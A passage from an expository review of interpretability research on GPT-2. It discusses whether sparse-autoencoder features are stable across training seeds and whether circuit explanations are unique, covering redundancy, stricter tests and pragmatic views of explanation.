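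Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, differing only in their seeds, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the proportion of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

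Removing the unstable features increased the model's prediction loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

Different runs found different directions for the unstable features, but those directions lay in nearly the same lower-dimensional part of the space, so the features weren't just noise. Two maps can similarly cover the same ground using different axes, such as north and east on one and northeast and northwest on the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 of the true features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but not the individual features. In such cases, the shared part of the space is a better unit of explanation than any single direction.

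Agreement between runs also helps detect meaningless explanations. When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic methods still gave many features high-scoring descriptions.

#### Attempts to improve agreement

An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the f's instead of fixing how many can be active, had almost no unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments, but it reconstructed the vectors less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss of accuracy by pooling features from several full training runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training the combined dictionary briefly.

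In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) instead require the inner product of each feature's direction and its detecting vector to equal 1. This made dictionaries from different seeds more similar and improved reconstruction. They argue that another method, archetypal autoencoders, had appeared stable only because its runs shared a starting point. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence only if the runs start independently.

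Identifying stable features may not always require multiple runs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, and ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature was to its neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones.

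### Whether uniqueness matters

#### Redundancy is a fact about the network

One reply is that a single correct explanation can include several circuits. If a building has two staircases, we can describe both, and neither is the only real way upstairs. Chen and colleagues similarly consider their circuits meaningful and causally relevant, but regard each as one of many ways the model can perform the task.

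Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that a circuit a researcher has found is the only one. A full explanation would also have to describe the alternatives and how they interact. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found three edges that could perform the task with 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left the accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which on its own would have suggested that none of them mattered, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

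Redundancy also explains only some of the conflicts. It can explain why a network contains two working circuits, but not why the same neuron could be said to compute either "not both" or XOR, or why different software settings lead to disagreements about the same circuitry.

#### Stricter tests would remove rivals

Another reply is that the tests are too weak. Some improvements clearly help. Matching all of GPT-2's probabilities made its circuits more alike, and inserting values from other questions exposed the misleading group of 12 neurons. Makou and colleagues found that many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in a circuit, even those the search didn't select. In their experiments, this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by up to 85 percentage points.

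Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and include reasons for whatever it leaves out. This could rule out some of the rival logic gates, because forcing neurons into combinations that never normally occur would show which gate gives the right output. But nobody has shown that such requirements would leave only one explanation for a typical network.

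Supporters of this reply concede that existing tests don't establish a unique mechanism. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), this matters even to someone who believes that every network implements one true algorithm, because researchers still need evidence to identify it. Preferring simpler explanations can help, but several may be equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

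#### Prediction and control may be enough

The third reply is that explanations don't need to be unique if they are useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating features as a practical way of dividing up a network's internal space, not as a complete list of what the network really uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to do with it. Similarly, in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

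Barez and colleagues distinguish this pragmatic approach, which aims at specific safety tasks, from trying to understand a model completely. The pragmatic approach works well for some purposes. For example, a researcher who wants to change one answer needs to find only one set of neurons that changes it, even if another set would also work.

Finding and disabling a circuit that produces a harmful answer doesn't show that the model can no longer produce that answer, because another circuit may also be able to produce it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test but fail on the real goal.

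Some practical uses also need different analysts to agree. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of how they work, and Mahale asks whether a circuit could serve as evidence. The proposed standard requires at least 80% of reasonable analyses to lead to the same statement, or 95% in a stricter version. For GPT-2, only 41% of analyses led to the most common statement.
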